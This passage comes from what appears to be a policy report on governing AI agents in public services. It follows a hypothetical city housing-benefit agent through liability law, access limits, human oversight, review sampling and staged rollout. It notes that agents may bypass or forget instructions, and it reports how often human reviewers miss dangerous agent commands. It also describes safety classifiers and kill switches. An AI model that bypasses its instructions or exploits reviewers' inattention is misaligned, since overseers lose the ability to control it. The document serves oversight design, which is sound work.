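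These rules leave some people without a remedy. Mills found that about 26% of people trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, though few realise that the formal routes to compensation for bad advice will not apply. Loosemore (2026) argues in *Latest Agentic Score* that the government should set its own rules for agents that use public services on citizens' behalf, because the consequences can be serious and correcting mistakes is a different problem in public services.

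The housing office may face this problem soon, since a tenant's personal agent could enter the wrong income on an application. The city should decide in advance how to confirm that the tenant authorised the agent, and how the tenant can correct the agent's mistakes without facing a fraud investigation.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer, such as a city, becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, the new provider must meet the requirements for risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment.

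Suppose the supplier sells the housing agent only for drafting, and the city's IT staff give it permission to decide renewals. The city would then become the provider of a high-risk system. The supplier would normally have to give the city the necessary information and reasonable technical help, unless it had clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The city should check for such a statement before changing any permissions. The city would usually be safer having the supplier develop and sell the renewals version under its own name, which would leave the city with a deployer's duties.

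Deployers still have considerable duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs, and suspend it if a serious risk appears. As Reed and colleagues observe, most of these are duties to take care, so a deployer can meet them and still harm someone.

### Product liability and the remaining gaps

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If it refuses, they will presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

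The directive also covers companies further up the supply chain than most of the rules above do. The developer of a defective component, such as a language model, can be liable alongside the company that sold the finished product. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that their own updates introduce. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer, so a city that rebuilds its agent could face claims.

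However, the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not qualify by themselves, although they are the most likely harms from a housing agent.

Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. A tenant who has lost money would usually have no contract with the developer and would have to prove that it was at fault, with little access to the evidence. The EU had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier but withdrew it. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new law in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

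Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Removing that defence does not prove that anyone was negligent. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), that American courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers liable without fault. Claimants would then have to show carelessness in testing, release or monitoring, which is difficult while people still disagree about what reasonable care involves. Srinivasan (2026) wants lawmakers to require systems that make agents' actions traceable, so that courts do not have to improvise after a disaster.

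### Should the deployer always pay?

One way to close these gaps is strict liability, under which the deployer pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes a version in which whoever runs a model is liable for its actions, regardless of who trained it. For example, if Google ran Kimi, a Chinese model, on its own hardware, Google would be liable. The post argues that companies would then invest far more in safeguards and could not escape liability by choosing an open-source model.

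The rule would also be clear to affected people, who could claim compensation without working out which company caused the fault. Courts have already resisted some attempts to shift responsibility to users. In June 2026, for example, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, as Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability*.

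The main objection is that a deployer may have to pay for a defect it could neither see nor repair. The housing office cannot correct a flaw in the model's training by taking more care, and the developer has less reason to correct it if somebody else pays. Small organisations might give up useful agents, while large suppliers could use their contracts to avoid sharing the cost. The think tank interface points to the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which it describes as shifting liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once a vehicle is sufficiently autonomous. It would be odd if a deployer's liability for an agent stayed the same as its control over the agent declined.

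The two positions are easier to reconcile if the law separates compensation from the final division of costs. The city could compensate a tenant promptly without arguing about fault, then recover a share from the supplier or developer according to what each knew and controlled. This seems fairest for a public service, because the city chose the agent and tenants did not. It depends on the city having good logs and a contract that lets it recover the money.

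Insurance could cover losses that the city cannot recover. Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI* discusses requiring deployers of certain high-risk systems to carry insurance or pay into a shared compensation fund. Either would protect tenants if the responsible company went bankrupt. But premiums reward deployers for taking care only when insurers can tell safer agents from riskier ones, and a flat contribution to a fund would not reward care.

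### One wrongly refused renewal

Suppose the city adopts the version in which the agent approves straightforward renewals and a caseworker decides every possible refusal. A tenant earns €1,500 a month, below the income limit of €2,000. After a model update, the agent mistakes the monthly payslip for a weekly one and calculates an income of €6,500 a month (1,500 × 52 ÷ 12). The caseworker sees only that figure and signs the refusal. The tenant loses €600 in support and falls behind on the rent.

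The city should restore the support at once and pay the missing €600 plus any late fees, because it chose to use the agent and made the decision. It should not pass the blame to the caseworker, whose screen did not show the payslip. The named owner is responsible for correcting that screen.

The city can then try to recover the cost. If the supplier installed the new model without giving the notice the contract requires, the city has a good claim against it. If the city received the notice and skipped its own test, it should bear most of the cost. If the developer knew the update made the model worse at reading payslips and told nobody, it deserves a share of the blame. But the city may have no contract with the developer and would then have to rely on the supplier to pursue the claim.

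The Product Liability Directive would not cover the missing €600. If the tenant developed medically recognised depression after an eviction, they might have a claim against the supplier or the developer, provided they could prove that the defect caused the depression.

The supplier also has to correct the agent, and the product team should test the correction before the agent handles more payslips. Meanwhile, the housing office should use its logs to find every refusal since the update and have caseworkers check the pay period in each file. Other tenants may have lost support for the same reason and not appealed.

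## Setting limits and human oversight

When the housing agent misread the tenant's payslip, no check in the software flagged an income that had apparently more than quadrupled. A limit that held back any case with such a jump would have caught the mistake, and a caseworker with the payslip on screen might have caught it too. The city should set its limits first, because they determine how much is left for people to check.

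### Turning the assessment into limits

The most basic limit is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. IMDA's example is a coding assistant that may not need to search the web because it already has the latest software documentation. The housing agent needs to read the files of households whose renewals are due and write a proposed decision. It does not need to change anyone's bank details, open tax files or delete records, so its account should not allow it to.

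That account should belong to the agent alone. IMDA recommends giving the agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and linking it to a person or department responsible for the agent. A central register of these identities and their permissions helps an organisation find agents no longer in use and withdraw their access. The logs should distinguish actions the agent takes independently from those it takes on behalf of a particular caseworker. As a rule of thumb, no one should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

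Existing login systems handle some of this badly because they typically assume a single user with fixed permissions, while an agent may work for several caseworkers with different permissions or start other agents.

An agent's authority should also expire. At Terminal 3, the data privacy company with the payroll agent, the human resources director issues a new digital credential before each monthly run. The credential lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, then blocks and logs any that it doesn't allow.

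The housing office could issue a similar credential each morning that covers that day's 2,500 renewals and sets a maximum payment per household and a cap on proposed refusals. If the agent normally proposes refusing about 10% of renewals, the city would expect about 250 proposed refusals a day. A cap of 300 would almost never stop the agent by chance, but it would stop the agent if a faulty update made it start turning households down in large numbers. A fault that added only 20 wrong refusals a day would usually leave the total under the cap, so the city would need another way to find it.

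### Why instructions are not enough

If the agent's account has no permission to change bank details, the database will reject the change whatever the model produces. Writing the same limits into the agent's instructions would be quicker and cheaper for the city, but a model interprets an instruction along with everything else in the case and, as IMDA warned about OpenClaw, may bypass or forget it.

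IMDA prefers system limits to instructions, especially for high-risk actions, partly because instructions tend to vary between users. The same reasoning applies to procedures. If someone must confirm the pay period before a refusal, software that locks the refusal form until they do is more dependable than a reminder to the agent.

Fixed rules work only where people can define the problem in advance. A rule can block a refusal letter that lacks an appeal deadline, but it cannot detect a misleading letter or an implausible explanation for a tenant's irregular income. For risks like these, IMDA accepts that a second model may be the most effective check.

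A second model that checks an agent's actions will also make mistakes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in one experiment. The classifier is useful, but it would be a poor substitute for removing permissions the agent never needed.

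### Stopping the agent and restoring the service

The agent's named owner needs to be able to stop it without its cooperation, for example by cancelling its credentials. Stopping the agent should leave every case in a safe state, with unsent refusals still unsent and existing payments continuing. IMDA also recommends denying actions by default when the approval system fails or supervisors are unreachable. For the housing office, this has to mean denying the agent permission to act without denying the tenant a payment.

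Restoring the service is harder. About 12,500 renewals fall due each week. If the city has kept 500 hours of caseworkers' time a month for checking, it has about 125 hours a week, enough to check 1,250 cases at six minutes each. Deciding a case from scratch probably takes longer, so staff would probably clear less than a tenth of the work. Before it launches the agent, the city needs a plan for the rest, such as extending every household's support for a month while the supplier reinstates the previous model. It should also rehearse the plan to find problems before a real stoppage, such as nobody having the authority to extend payments.

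### Forms of oversight and Article 14

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three positions from which a person can oversee an agent. Someone "in the loop" approves each decision, someone "on the loop" monitors the system and handles exceptions, and someone "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results. Auditing after the event is a form of over-the-loop oversight. It suits large volumes of decisions but reveals harm to individuals late, when, for example, a tenant may already be in arrears.

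An organisation can combine these forms of oversight. A caseworker could approve each refusal, a supervisor could watch the day's totals and stop the agent if they looked wrong, and the outside auditor could examine a sample every month. IMDA suggests requiring prior approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The housing office could hold for approval any renewal in which the household's income has doubled since last year. For the riskiest decisions, it could require the caseworker to write down a reason before approving or rejecting.

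Article 14 of the EU AI Act leaves room for all these arrangements. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to:

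- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

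The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers a matching duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A caseworker who has the authority to overrule the agent but only one minute per case lacks the necessary support.

Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Knowing about automation bias is also much easier than resisting it, so the city could train every caseworker on it and still have ineffective oversight.

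### Permissions in Tencent's CodeBuddy

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has tried to reserve its engineers' attention for important actions. Its coding agent, CodeBuddy, can plan, write, test and release software. In IMDA's case study, CodeBuddy may read files without approval but needs approval to change them, and that approval lasts only for the session. It also needs approval to contact websites or run system commands. Approval for commands is permanent for the project or the type of command. Rules determine whether the agent may use an external tool without asking, must ask first or may not use it at all.

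Users and organisations can relax these defaults for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to live systems or sensitive data. When CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command, it explains the command and any side effects in plain language. For example, it might tell the engineer that a database backup will not alter the original. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, the engineer has to approve it separately.

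The weakest part of the design is probably the permanent approval for commands. A system command can do more damage than a change to one file, yet its approval lasts longer. The system must then detect any dangerous variation of the approved command. Users of other agents also grant standing permissions freely. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Tencent's case study gives no figures on how many harmful commands its engineers stop.

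The housing office could use the same principle with different settings. Reading files is fairly harmless in a software project, but opening a tenant's bank statements is an intrusion in itself, so the agent should have free access only to the files on that day's list. No caseworker should be able to give standing approval for refusals.

### What review costs and what it misses

Reviewing all 50,000 cases a month at six minutes each would take 5,000 hours. That is full-time work for nearly 40 caseworkers, if each has 130 hours a month for reviews. Reviewing 10% would take 500 hours, which is work for about four caseworkers.

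The saving is large, but its effect on tenants depends on which cases the city picks. The table assumes that the agent decides all 50,000 cases and makes 250 errors, and that reviewers catch nine out of ten errors in the cases they see.

| Cases reviewed | Hours | Errors in those cases | Errors caught | Errors that reach a household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 5,000 | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| 5,000 chosen well, containing 80% of errors | 500 | 200 | 180 | 70 |
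| 5,000 chosen at random | 500 | 25 | About 22 | About 228 |
| 5,000 chosen poorly, containing 4% of errors | 500 | 10 | 9 | 241 |

A poor way of choosing cases for review can easily look sensible. Suppose the city reviews the cases in which the agent reports low confidence. These may be mostly untidy files that the agent handled correctly, while clear monthly payslips that it misread as weekly ones go unreviewed. Reviewers would then catch fewer errors than if they had picked files at random.

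The results would also be falsely reassuring, because nine errors in 5,000 cases suggests an error rate of about 0.2%, when the true rate is 0.5%. To guard against this, the city could choose 1,000 of the 5,000 cases at random. It would expect about five errors among them each month, and after a few months it could tell whether the targeted selection was missing most of the errors.

Even if reviewers checked every decision, 25 wrong ones would get through each month, five times the council's limit. The city therefore has to prevent errors before decisions reach a reviewer, for example by having ordinary software check the pay period and calculate the income.

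Sending every possible refusal to a caseworker is another form of selection. If possible refusals make up 10% of cases, reviewing them would also take at least 500 hours, and probably more because the caseworker has to make the decision. The caseworker would see every wrong refusal but no wrong approvals, so the city would still need to check a random sample of approvals.

### Do reviewers catch errors?

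The assumption that reviewers catch nine errors in ten looks optimistic. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

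Anthropic used this result to justify making its own automated check the default, so it had a stake in the comparison. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. Caseworkers who know that a household's rent depends on them may do much better. Even so, the decline over a session is a warning for an office that expects one person to approve hundreds of cases.

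People can also miss errors when they have time to check and believe they have checked properly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The researchers had warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time.

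People with more skill in the underlying task fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For the housing office, this suggests choosing reviewers who know the benefit rules well, even if they have rarely used an agent.

Visible failures also made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught half of the hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one in eleven when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the pattern is discouraging for work in which nearly every case is correct.

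Effort and attitude also affect whether people correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. If an office requires a long form to overrule the agent but only one click to agree with it, staff are therefore likely to agree too often. An office that wants written reasons should require them for both choices.

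A better display may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a screen that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The caseworker still needs to see the payslip, but the city should test whether showing it reduces wrong refusals, rather than rely on staff saying they prefer the new screen.

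Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the attention and judgement that oversight requires. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses at important points. Their position paper draws on research into automation but does not test how well these measures work with agents. Rotation needs few resources, so the housing office could try it anyway.

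### How approval habits change with experience

Usage data show that people give agents more freedom over time. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users new to Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

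Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can intervene.

The interruptions are weaker evidence of careful oversight than they appear. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), but another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more help. Anthropic also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test before release. A tenant's refusal letter takes effect as soon as it arrives, so watching the agent and interrupting it would be a poor substitute for approving the letter before it is sent.

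People may pay closer attention when they are asked to make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presented. Some of that difference must come from plans containing more to disagree with. Still, the finding supports asking a caseworker for one decision about a household, with the evidence attached, instead of separate approvals for opening a file, reading a payslip and drafting a letter.

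*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code in public software projects over about seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. They also wrote fewer comments, averaging 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews and 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient in general.

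Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they could not measure the quality of the code. If the agents had improved, approving more of their work with fewer comments would have been reasonable.

### Warning signs and planted cases

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long each review takes. A low override rate or short review times may mean that reviewers are approving actions without checking them. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from those of other reviewers.

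All these measures need careful interpretation. A caseworker who reviews 1,250 randomly chosen cases a month would see about six errors. Even one who caught every error would, by chance, record three or fewer overrides in about one month in eight. A manager who treated that as negligence would often be wrong, and might encourage staff to make unnecessary overrides to protect themselves.

Review times can also make reviews seem more careful than they were. In the data Yu and colleagues studied, the median time between a code submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, even though reviewers were commenting less. The code had probably spent longer waiting in a queue. The housing office should therefore start timing when a caseworker opens a file, and record whether they opened the payslip.

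Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. They weren't typing for about 62% of that time when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. Monitoring software that counts keystrokes could therefore record careful reading as idleness.

A more elaborate approach looks for changes in how reviewers write. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) analysed comments in the same code-review dataset and found changes in individual reviewers' style that standard measures missed. Its classifier for habituated reviewers scored 0.74, where 1 is perfect. That may be accurate enough to prompt a closer look at a reviewer, but it is hardly accurate enough to judge an employee.

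Planted test cases measure the catch rate more directly. The city could invent households, insert known errors into the agent's proposed decisions about them, and mix those decisions into the review queue. Software must remove these cases before any letter or payment goes out. Staff should know that test cases exist, but not which ones they are. Managers should use the results to fix screens and workloads before they consider blaming anyone.

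Suppose the city plants 40 such cases a month, which would take about four hours to review. If caseworkers catch 90% of errors, they should miss about four. An alarm set at eight or more misses would go off by chance about one month in 24, but would detect a drop in the catch rate to 70% about 94% of the time.

Planted cases test only the errors that somebody thought to include, so the auditor should keep adding mistakes found in appeals and random samples. A monthly payslip read as a weekly one would be a good first choice because it would show whether caseworkers can see the pay period. If the alarm goes off, the city should give the agent fewer cases each day until reviewers are catching enough errors again.

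## Expanding deployment in stages

If the housing office gave the agent all 50,000 monthly renewals on the first day, it could hardly take them back when something went wrong, because no staff would be ready to handle them. In a staged deployment, an organisation avoids this problem by expanding the agent's users, tools or tasks in steps, taking each step only if the evidence from the last one supports it.

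### What to hold back at first

IMDA suggests limiting which users, tools or systems an early stage includes. The housing office could begin with its most experienced caseworkers, leave out the link to the outside payment service, and let the agent work on a copy of the case database so that it cannot damage the original. The office could also limit the tasks, for example by giving the agent renewals but not new applications.

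Where possible, the office should widen one of these at a time. If it adds new caseworkers and new applications in the same month and errors rise, it will not know which change to reverse.

A new task can also bring new legal duties. Albu reports that the FCA warns that some agent products may not need its authorisation at first but may need it once they have evolved. Its main concern is agents that go from giving information to moving money or arranging loans. A plan should therefore mark the stage at which different rules begin to apply.

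### GovTech's coding agents

Singapore's GovTech gave its developers two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. According to IMDA, GovTech first tested for common failures and attacks, including invented output and compromised MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that makes an outside tool available to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for such connections.

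In the first phase, only GovTech's own employees could use the agents, because the agency could train a small group in one organisation more easily than the whole government. The agents could plan and carry out several steps in a developer's own environment but could not connect to any MCP server. They also could not work on critical infrastructure or on systems with extensive access to data.

During this phase, GovTech set up central logging and monitoring. It also tested initial rules for MCP that let developers connect only to approved servers, and only from an isolated environment. Testers simulated attacks to check whether these protections held.

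The second phase was just beginning when IMDA published the case in May 2026. In this phase, developers in other government agencies receive the agents first, followed by outside vendors and contractors. MCP connections, starting with the design tool Figma, go first to GovTech's own developers, so experienced users test new features before newer users receive them.

GovTech also changed some controls because of what it had learned. Developers had faced too many approval requests, so they can now run an agent in an isolated part of their computer, where it can carry out some commands without asking for approval. The agency also replaced a complicated setup for MCP with the coding tools' own isolation features and a gateway managed by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Simpler controls may be safer if they give developers less reason to work around them, but the gateway makes GovTech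 dependent on another supplier.

The order of these steps is sensible, and other organisations could copy it. It is harder to judge whether the first phase went well enough to justify the second, because the case study gives no incident counts or error rates and mentions no conditions that GovTech set in advance. The benefits of expanding are often easier to count. *Harnessing the Potential of Gen-AI Coding Assistants in Public Sector Software Development* (Ng, Fauzi et al., 2024), an earlier GovTech study, found that Copilot made coding and related tasks 21–28% faster.

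GovTech has been piloting a separate set of agents with some public officers before rolling them out to about 150,000 officers, according to GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* (2026). GovTech is also building a registry that records who owns each agent and what the agent does.

### What a clean pilot proves

Companies often don't know how accurate an agent has to be before they expand its use. Respondents in the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) asked whether 90% accuracy was enough or they needed 95%, and whether it was enough to match human staff. An agent handling 50,000 cases a month would get 5,000 wrong at 90% accuracy and 2,500 wrong at 95%.

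For the housing agent, a serious error is a wrong decision that would harm a household if nobody caught it. If the agent makes such errors at a rate *p*, and one error does not make another more likely, the chance of *n* cases in a row without a serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, because an agent with any higher rate would complete *n* cases without a serious error less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately *p* = 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

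A pilot of 500 cases without a serious error is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to 3/500, or 0.6%. At 50,000 cases a month, that would be up to 300 serious errors a month. The council's limit of five wrong decisions a month is a rate of 0.01%, and showing that the agent is below it takes about 30,000 cases without a wrong decision. At 500 cases a month, that would take five years.

Reviewers also have to check every case, which takes 3,000 hours for 30,000 cases at six minutes each. If they catch only nine errors in ten, the city needs about 33,000 cases for the same bound, and if they catch half, it needs 60,000. Past files take less time to check because caseworkers have already decided them, so staff need to review only the files where the agent disagrees with the caseworker. But this method misses any mistake that both made.

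A good agent can also fail such a strict test. An agent that makes a serious error in one case in 50,000, a fifth of the limit, would still have about a 45% chance of making at least one in 30,000 cases. The city could allow for this by also passing an agent that makes only one serious error in its first 47,000 cases. This second chance would raise the probability of passing an agent exactly at the limit from 5% to about 8%, so the city should decide beforehand how many chances to give.

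### Why even that bound may be too optimistic

The rule of three holds only if later cases resemble the earlier ones. If the pilot uses volunteers who know the benefit rules well, its results may not apply to new staff, who catch fewer mistakes and phrase their requests differently. The bound also covers only the tasks in the pilot. Handling 30,000 renewals correctly is not evidence that an agent can handle new applications, which involve different documents and have no previous decision to compare against. Small groups of tenants need their own counts, and a change to the agent itself can make the old count irrelevant.

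Linked errors are easier to overlook. Suppose the 500 households in a pilot work for 25 employers, and the agent reads each employer's payslips either all correctly or all wrongly. The pilot has tested only 25 payslip formats, so the bound is 3/25, and the agent could be misreading up to 12% of the formats in use. The city would learn more by spreading the pilot over more employers than by adding households from the same ones.

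### Writing the conditions in advance

Before each stage begins, the housing office should write down what would make it move up a stage, stay or move back, so that it is harder to explain away a disappointing result later. The table gives one possible plan for the version in which the agent approves straightforward renewals and caseworkers decide every possible refusal. The office draws cases at random from all renewals, so that the cases in each stage resemble those in the next.

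| Stage | Checks | Move up | Stay | Move back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past files | Staff review every disagreement with the original decision | 3,000 files in a row without a serious error | After any serious error: correct the fault and start again on new files | Not applicable |
| 500 live cases a month | A caseworker checks every decision before it takes effect | 1,500 cases without a serious error | After one serious error: restart the count | Two serious errors in a month |
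| 5,000 live cases a month | The same | 30,000 cases with no serious error, or 47,000 with one | After a second serious error: restart the count | Three serious errors in a month |
| 50,000 live cases a month | Caseworkers decide possible refusals and check 1,000 approvals at random | Not applicable | While no condition for moving back applies | Two serious errors in a month's random sample |

An agent with a perfect record would reach full volume after nine months of live use. The third stage would take about 500 hours of checking a month, which is all the time the city has set aside. At that stage, an agent exactly at the council's limit would make three serious errors in about one month out of seventy, while an agent ten times worse would do so in about seven months out of eight.

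The last step both removes the check on approvals and raises the volume. The city could separate these changes by removing the check at 5,000 cases a month before raising the volume. The random sample in the final stage is far too small to confirm a rate of 0.01%, so the evidence for taking that step has to come from cases that caseworkers checked earlier.

The outside auditor should confirm the counts, since the team that runs the agent will usually want to expand it. The plan should also set a deadline for reaching full volume, such as 18 months. If the agent has not met the conditions by then, the city should decide whether to keep it at a lower stage permanently or stop using it.

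### Testing under a regulator

Some regulators supervise a stage of deployment themselves. In the FCA's AI Live Testing, financial firms try out AI systems on real customers with help from the regulator and its technical partner, Advai. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* divide the work into three phases. The firm first discusses the system's purpose, governance and main risks with the FCA. Next, they examine whether the firm's planned tests and monitoring address those risks. Finally, the firm runs the system in the live market, monitors it against the agreed measures, and evaluates the results with the FCA.

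To be accepted, a firm needs a well-developed prototype, some test results and a plan to deploy within months. The FCA may give the firm individual guidance, waive or modify a requirement, or suspend its participation at any time. The firm must discuss any material change in how it uses the AI. Participation is not an audit or a certificate, so a firm should not present it to customers as proof of safety.

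*AI Live Testing* (Towers, 2026) explains that the FCA tests the whole system, including human oversight and the checks on inputs and outputs, because a model's risks depend on how a firm uses it. Each test lasts until there is enough monitoring data for a comprehensive view of risks and benefits, but the terms set no general standard for how much data is enough.

The second group has eight firms, including Barclays, Lloyds and UBS, and the uses they are testing include payments by agents (Retail Banker International, 2026). Their tests began in April 2026 and should finish by the end of the year. The FCA (2026) plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so there are no overall results yet.

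The EU AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which companies can develop and test AI systems before putting them on the market. Every member state must set up at least one. The AI Omnibus postponed the original deadline of 2 August 2026, and FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update* gives the new date as 2 August 2027. The law firm CMS describes plans for an additional EU-level sandbox, which the Commission's AI Office would run from 2028.

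Under Article 57 of the Act, a company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith will not be fined under the Act for what happens in the sandbox, but it remains liable for any damage to other people. On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed common principles for sandboxes in all sectors, which allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

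The best-known evidence on sandboxes concerns fundraising. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms entering the FCA's original sandbox for financial technology raised about 15% more capital afterwards than firms that did not enter. The FCA also reports that applications to its sandbox and a related service rose by 49% in a year. Neither figure measures safety, which would require comparing complaints, losses or wrongful refusals among customers of firms inside the sandbox with those among customers of similar firms outside it. Until someone makes that comparison, there is better evidence that sandboxes help companies launch products than that they protect people from harm by those products.

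### Waymo and the freeways

Driverless cars have a much longer safety record than most AI agents. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026). Waymo expanded by place and by type of road. It had started driving on freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

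On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets.

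The mileage figures could still be correct despite the bar. They are an average over all the roads the cars used, probably mostly city streets, and a car can have an excellent average while handling a rare situation badly. Similarly, an agent that processes most renewals perfectly could fail on a type of payslip it seldom sees.

Because Waymo had treated freeways as a separate stage, the California DMV could stop its freeway rides without stopping its rides on city streets. Waymo could also return to the previous stage, testing with trained specialists, which continues, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

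Waymo's return to freeways earlier in the year had gone less well. Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and to corrective steps by Waymo, but its cars entered construction zones again. The DMV now requires Waymo to show that its corrections work. A useful test would count encounters with construction closures instead of miles. By the rule of three, about 3,000 encounters without an incursion would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 leads to an incursion. Waymo could collect many of these encounters on test tracks or with a specialist in the car.

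### Who bears the risk of the early stages?

Even a small first stage exposes people to an agent when it has been tested least. Waymo's passengers choose to ride, but the workers in a construction zone have no say, and neither do the tenants whose renewals the city selects for its pilot. These workers and tenants bear the risk so that others can have a safer service later.

Staging greatly reduces total harm. At an error rate of 0.5%, a stage of 500 cases would produce two or three wrong decisions in the first month instead of about 250, and caseworkers would have a chance to catch them before they took effect. Waiting also has a downside if the agent would make fewer mistakes than the staff it assists. One firm told the FCA that people expect near-perfect results from AI even when no human could achieve them.

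Even with a lower total, the city may treat the first 500 households unfairly. Choosing them at random at least prevents it from starting in the district least likely to complain. For tests outside a sandbox, the EU AI Act generally requires that participants give informed consent and that the tester be able to reverse decisions. Tenants are hardly free to refuse, so the city should let them ask for a caseworker without delaying their payments, and should compensate them immediately for any mistake.

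Before running a live pilot, the city should also learn as much as it can from past files, because a wrong answer there cannot cause anyone to lose their support. Past files cannot show whether caseworkers will keep checking carefully or whether tenants will understand the agent's letters. Those questions justify a live pilot, which should be no larger than needed to answer them.

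## Monitoring, incidents and deciding when to reassess

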